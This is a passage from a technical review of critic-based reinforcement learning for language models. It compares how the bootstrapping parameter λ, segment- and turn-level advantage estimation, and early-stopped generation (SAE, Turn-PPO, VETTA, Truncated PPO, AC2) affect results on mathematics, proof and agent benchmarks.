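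Batch size accounts for part of the remaining disagreement. In the largest mathematics runs of Wei and colleagues, α = 0.5 and α = 1.5 performed equally well, and Hu and colleagues used twice as many responses per update. A batch that large should leave little noise for bootstrapping to remove. Qi and colleagues found that some bootstrapping sped up learning with 256 responses per update, which fits this explanation, but Wei and colleagues saw no difference between those two α values at that size.

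The VC-PPO sweep is harder to reconcile with the batch-size results. For a 4,000-token response, its best setting of 0.99 corresponds to an α of 0.025, a quarter of the value that did worst in mathematics with batches of 256 or more responses. Going by those results, 0.99 should have done worse than λ = 1 unless Yuan and colleagues used very small batches. It scored 12.5 points higher, while the largest gap between PPO versions in Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs was 1.8 points. VC-PPO's batch size is unknown, though the *VAPO* team, also at ByteDance, used mini-batches of 512.

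Other differences could have worsened the results of the λ = 1 run. Its responses could be twice as long as those in the mathematics runs, which probably made its gradients noisier. It also used PPO's ordinary clipping with an update for each mini-batch. Qi and colleagues found that λ = 1 training collapsed with this combination until they changed the clipping rule. If λ = 1 learns more slowly, as it did in BPCO, a short run would also make it look worse than it is.

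Some of the benefit of a low λ might not require an informative critic. If the critic's prediction hardly changes during a response, λ = 0.99 concentrates the update on the last few hundred tokens. With normalized advantages, the last token of a 4,000-token response would get about nine times the weight it has at λ = 1. Training mainly on the end of each response could reduce noise or protect the reasoning pattern that the model had already learned. Multiplying the λ = 1 advantages by 0.99^(T−t) would test this, because it reproduces the concentration without using the critic's later predictions.

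An experiment would have to start every run from the same pretrained critic, keep the critic's output within the reward range and train it on observed rewards to separate the other causes. It could compare λ_policy values of 0.99, 0.9997 and 1 at both 256 and 8,192 responses per update. Each run could make one update per batch, so that clipping has no effect, and continue until it stops improving.

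## Learning from the critic without waiting for the final reward

In the experiments on λ_policy, every response ran to its end and received a reward, even when λ gave that reward little weight. Generating long responses takes a lot of compute. If the critic could judge an unfinished response well enough, generation could stop early and training could use the critic's prediction in place of the final reward. Critics are rarely accurate enough for this from one token to the next, but λ applies per step, and a step does not have to be a single token.

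If each step is an agent's turn, a reward 20 turns away still has a weight of 0.36 at λ = 0.95. If each step is a token and those turns contain 2,000 tokens, the weight is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Longer steps also give the critic larger changes to detect. In a 1,000-token response with even odds of success, the chance of success typically changes by 0.016 over one token and about 0.16 over a hundred, if progress is spread evenly.

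### Bootstrapping at segment boundaries

Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, start a new segment wherever the policy generates a token to which it had given a probability below 0.2. They reason that predictable tokens continue a line of thought, while surprising ones often begin a new one. Their method, SAE, applies λ only at these boundaries:

A_t = δ_t + λ_t A_{t+1}

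Here λ_t equals λ if token t+1 starts a segment, and 1 otherwise. Within a segment, the critic's predictions cancel, as they do when λ = 1. Apart from the baseline, only the predictions made just before a new segment's first token remain, and the final reward is weighted by λ raised to the number of segment boundaries ahead.

In the four-token example, the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. If λ is 0.5 and a segment starts at token three, the first token's estimate is half the critic's prediction at token three (0.3) plus half the reward. A correct answer has a reward of 1, so the first token's advantage is 0.15 + 0.5 − 0.5 = +0.15. The reward has a weight of 0.5 in this estimate, compared with 0.125 when every token is a step.

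Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each update used 4,096 responses of up to 8,192 tokens, and all PPO runs started with a pretrained critic. The table gives accuracy in percent after 600 steps, except for GRPO, which became unstable after about 400.

| Test | GRPO (400 steps) | PPO, λ = 1 | PPO, length-adaptive λ | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.4 | 34.8 | 35.4 | 38.5 |
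| AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 29.2 | 25.4 | 30.2 |
| AMC, an easier competition | 74.1 | 74.9 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| BeyondAIME | 15.3 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
| Average | 38.1 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 41.0 |

The two ordinary PPO runs tied on average, although the length-adaptive one (α = 0.2) took only about 20% of its estimate from the observed reward. That fits the batch-size experiments, in which bootstrapping had little noise to remove when batches were large. SAE's average lead is about two points, and its three-point lead on AIME 2024 is one problem out of 30. SAE also beat GRPO and PPO at λ = 1 with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters, and on programming and science problems.

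The theoretical argument for SAE is weaker than these results. Gong and colleagues bound the error of the advantage estimate for segments of equal length M, assuming that the critic's errors shrink towards the end of the response. The bound falls as M grows. But with λ fixed, longer segments also give the observed reward more weight, so the theorem compares different amounts of bootstrapping. A token-level λ of 0.9995 gives the reward the same weight as λ = 0.95 with 100-token segments, and almost the same bound if the critic's error changes little within a segment. In preliminary experiments, segments of equal length did not make training more efficient, which suggests that any benefit depends on where the boundaries fall. The exact threshold seems less important, since values from 0.05 to 0.9 all beat the baselines on the four-billion-parameter model.

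To test the estimates directly, the researchers sampled 32 continuations from each end of randomly chosen segments and assigned the difference in success rate to every token in the segment. SAE's advantages correlated with this reference more strongly than GAE's did at any λ they tried. The test may favor SAE, though, because the reference measures changes over segments, which is also what SAE is built to estimate.

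### One step per turn

When agents use tools or act in a simulated world, their replies alternate with messages from the environment, which gives natural boundaries between steps. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat a whole reply as one action. The critic makes one prediction per turn, at the end of the environment's latest message, and every token in the reply gets the same advantage. They argue that this also makes the critic's task more uniform, because with token-level steps the prefix usually grows by one token but sometimes by a whole block of text from the environment.

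They compared average rewards on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and on Sokoban. The two tasks use different reward scales.

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO over tokens | PPO over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
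| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO's gains are small on WebShop and larger on Sokoban. They may not come only from longer steps, because Turn-PPO also clips each reply as a unit. When a reply's overall probability changes too much, all its tokens stop contributing to the update. Replies were clipped far more often than individual tokens were in token-level PPO.

Li and colleagues found that λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 worked well when applied per turn, but state that both must stay at one when applied per token. This requirement is too strict for λ. In a ten-turn episode, λ = 0.9 gives the final reward a weight of 0.39 at the first turn. A per-token λ of about 0.9995 would give it a similar weight at the first of 2,000 tokens, and VC-PPO trained successfully even with λ = 0.95 once its critic was pretrained.

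Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, implemented Turn-PPO and token-level PPO separately and got mixed results. On Sokoban with sparse rewards, Turn-PPO solved 78% of puzzles and token-level PPO solved 35%. On ScienceWorld, a text environment with scientific tasks, Turn-PPO succeeded 51% of the time and token-level PPO 41%. But token-level PPO did better on WebShop with both model sizes they tested.

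The paper's own method, VETTA, computes turn advantages with λ = 0.95 and token advantages with λ = 1. It then subtracts the reply's average token advantage from each token advantage and adds the result to the turn advantage. All tokens in a reply share the same later rewards, so the subtraction removes those rewards and leaves only differences between the critic's predictions. The average includes predictions made after each token, so errors in those predictions can bias the gradient even though the token-level λ is 1.

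Even so, the subtraction helped. In a WebShop test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues got 72.8% success with the subtraction and 55.0% when they added the unadjusted token advantages to the turn advantages. The critic's training also mattered. With turn advantages alone, success was 68.0% when the critic was trained only on turns and 59.8% when it was trained on both turns and tokens. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise computes advantages over turns before passing them down to tokens, for agents that act on images.

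### Stopping before the end

SAE and these turn-level methods still need complete responses or episodes. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* partly removes that requirement. It generates at most 8,000 tokens per response in each training step, then updates the policy on the new tokens at λ = 0.95, assuming that the critic's prediction would not have changed at the cut. The cut has little effect on most tokens, because anything after it would have had a weight below 0.01 for tokens more than about 90 positions earlier. The next training step continues the response, up to a total of 24,000 tokens, and the critic learns only from the observed rewards of finished responses. The method scored 62 on AIME 2024, against 60 for VAPO, and needed about 60% less time than PPO with full responses.

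Wen and colleagues go further in AC2 (actor-critic with action chunking), published in September 2026. Where they trust the critic, AC2 leaves most long continuations unfinished. They describe it as the first method to use λ = 0 for language models with checkable rewards, and place earlier critic methods at or near λ = 1. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) similarly describes existing critics as only reducing variance. Both descriptions understate how much earlier methods bootstrapped. VAPO sets λ close to 1, but still takes 95% of its estimate from the critic on average.

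Each training step of AC2 works as follows:

1. The code draws 192 earlier responses from a store and cuts each at a random multiple of 10,000 tokens, keeping the part before the cut as a prefix. Some cuts fall at zero, which leaves only the problem.
2. The policy writes 16 continuations from each prefix. If the critic is trusted on that problem, generation stops after 10,000 tokens. Otherwise it runs to the end, within a total limit of 50,000 tokens.
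3. The critic scores the endpoint of each continuation that stopped early. A judge model grades the completed proofs.
4. The advantage of a continuation is its score minus the mean score of its group. All its new tokens get this advantage, and the tokens of the old prefix get no update.
5. The critic learns to predict the group's mean score from the prefix.
6. The policy writes one full response to each of 192 other problems. These responses only refill the store.

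If four continuations, none of them scored by a judge, ended with critic scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the group mean would be 0.4, which would also be the critic's target at the prefix. The advantages would be −0.2, 0, 0 and +0.2.

### Why this is λ = 0

If a step is a chunk of 10,000 tokens, the advantage at λ = 0 is a single TD error, which is the critic's prediction at the end of the chunk minus its prediction at the start. AC2 replaces the prediction at the start with the group mean, which estimates the same quantity because the value of a prefix is the average value of the prefixes that can follow it. In the notation of segmental advantage estimation, λ_t is one inside the chunk and zero at its end.

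Subtracting the group mean cancels any critic error that is the same at all 16 endpoints, so only differences between the errors affect the update. The cancellation fails when some continuations finish within 10,000 tokens and others do not, because the finished ones receive actual grades. An overly optimistic critic then favors unfinished continuations, and an overly pessimistic one favors finished ones. Both errors occurred on trusted problems where only some of the continuations finished. The group mean there was too high by an average of 0.17 at step 40 and too low by 0.07 at step 80.

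AC2 bootstraps the critic's targets for the same reason it bootstraps the advantages. When generation stops early, there is no reward to use as the target, so the target is an average of the critic's own later predictions. Most recent methods avoid bootstrapping by setting λ_critic to one. With λ_critic at zero over single tokens, information about the reward would move back one token per round of training. In AC2, a 50,000-token response contains only five chunks, so the information has to move back at most about five steps.

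Bootstrapped targets help only if they are more accurate than the prediction they correct. Wen and colleagues tested this at step 80 by completing 16 continuations from each of 256 prefixes. The critic's prediction at the prefix differed from the mean grade by 0.211 on average, while the group mean of the endpoint scores differed by only 0.065. Much of that improvement comes from continuations that finished within 10,000 tokens, for which the endpoint score is the grade itself. For the continuations that the critic scored, the error was 0.169. That is a better measure of the critic's accuracy, although 0.065 is the right measure of the targets' quality.

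### Deciding when to trust the critic

AC2 switches a problem from full continuations to 10,000-token chunks only when three conditions hold. The critic's average error over all prefixes from the last five steps must be below 0.20, and its error on that problem, when last sampled, must be below 0.18. The policy must also have written at least one proof that the judge scored at least six out of seven. In effect, each problem starts at λ = 1 and moves to λ = 0 once it meets these conditions. The average error first fell below 0.20 at step 7, and the share of sampled problems that qualified for chunks rose to about 70% by step 200.

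These tests measure whether the critic's predictions are too high or too low, not how well it ranks endpoints. A critic that gave every prefix of a problem the same score could pass if the policy's success rate hardly varied. When all continuations stopped early, the equal scores would produce zero advantages, so the critic would do little harm but the policy would learn nothing.

The second safeguard adds a correct proof from an earlier response to the critic's prompt. The policy model acts as the critic, and the prompt asks it for a score in steps of 0.1. Adding the proof lowered the critic's error at all four checkpoints tested.

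As a third safeguard, AC2 runs full continuations on a quarter of the trusted problems in each step. Even at step 200, therefore, only about half of the groups used shortened continuations (three quarters of the 70% that were trusted). These audits supply observed rewards for the policy and critic and show whether the critic's error is growing. Once a problem has passed, however, it stays trusted whatever the audits show.

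### AC2 against GRPO

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems. They tested it on the 60 olympiad proof problems in IMO-ProofBench, with 16 attempts at each. AC2's average score peaked at 20.57% of the available points, and GRPO's peaked at 18.50%.

AC2 passed GRPO's peak after 90 steps, while GRPO needed 120 to reach it. AC2 also used 2.5 times fewer decoding FLOPs (the arithmetic operations used to generate text). Taking fewer steps accounts for a factor of 1.33, and using less computation per step accounts for about 1.9. The per-step reduction comes partly from batch size, since AC2 generated 3,264 continuations and responses per step and GRPO generated 4,096. Decoding FLOPs exclude the critic's predictions, the judge, the processing of old prefixes and the parameter updates. They correlated well with total processor time across the steps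 of the main AC2 run (0.87), but there is no such check for GRPO.

Replaying old prefixes could have helped on its own by letting the policy practice the later parts of long proofs. To test this, Wen and colleagues ran GRPO from replayed prefixes, with full continuations and observed rewards. It performed much worse than AC2 with the same decoding compute, so replay alone does not explain the gain. Stopping early both reduces the compute needed per update and changes the advantages, and the comparison does not separate these two effects.

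The critic-based advantages correlated only moderately (0.39) with reward-based ones from the same continuations. Even a perfect critic would not reach a correlation of one, because the final grade also depends on chance after the first 10,000 tokens. However, about 30% of the continuations in this comparison had finished early and received the same score under both methods, which should raise the correlation.

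| Change to AC2 | Test score |
|---|---|
| None | Peak of 20.57% |
| No audits | Peak of 18.66% |
| Store refreshed only every ten steps | Leveled off at 17.90% |
| Only correct responses kept in the store | 17.35% at step 60, 14.67% at step 110 |
| Chunks of 2,000 tokens | Peak of 16.62% at step 100, 13.57% at step 120 |
| No per-problem accuracy test, groups or audits | 13.56% at step 30, 13.10% at step 40 |

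With 2,000-token chunks, the model kept pace with the main run until step 50 and then fell behind. Expected reward changes less over a shorter chunk, so the change is harder for the critic to detect. If a 50,000-token response has a 50% chance of success and progress is spread evenly, the typical change is about 0.22 over 10,000 tokens and 0.10 over 2,000. A change of 0.10 is a single step on the critic's scale and smaller than its usual error. Bootstrapped targets also have to pass through up to 25 chunks instead of five. But the shorter-chunk run allowed cuts at every 2,000 tokens too, so chunk length may not be the only cause.

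The per-problem test mattered early in training. In a run without it, Wen and colleagues trusted the critic on every problem as soon as its overall error was low enough, and the score fell between steps 30 and 40. Another run kept the test but also used no groups or audits. It scored 15.33% at step 40, when it trusted the critic on only 18% of sampled problems. This shows the danger of trusting a new critic on every problem, but the run without the test lasted only 20 steps, and a stricter overall threshold might have worked as well.

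The method performed about as well without groups. This variant sampled one chunk from each of 16 different prefixes of a trusted problem and used the critic's prediction at the prefix as the baseline, so the advantage was the plain TD error over the chunk. The critic's larger error at the prefix matters less because that prediction is only a baseline.

The AC2 experiments show that a policy can improve when many of its updates use only critic scores. They are much weaker evidence that λ = 0 is better than λ = 1. At the peak, AC2 led GRPO by about 9 points out of a possible 420 on the test set, and the run without audits beat GRPO by only 0.16 percentage points. When Wen and colleagues took the best of 16 attempts at each problem, AC2 and GRPO leveled off at about the same score. The comparison also used only one batch size for each method, and Wei and colleagues found that GRPO often catches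 up with bootstrapped methods as batches grow.

The task suits AC2 in two ways. Proofs can run to 50,000 tokens, which leaves a lot of generation to save, whereas a response shorter than 10,000 tokens would finish and receive its reward. The training set was also small enough to repeat, since 200 steps with 192 fresh problems each go through its 5,200 problems about seven times. Wen and colleagues consider the need for repetition the method's largest limitation. The accuracy test requires earlier full responses to the same problem, and no problem would have any in a single pass through a large training set.
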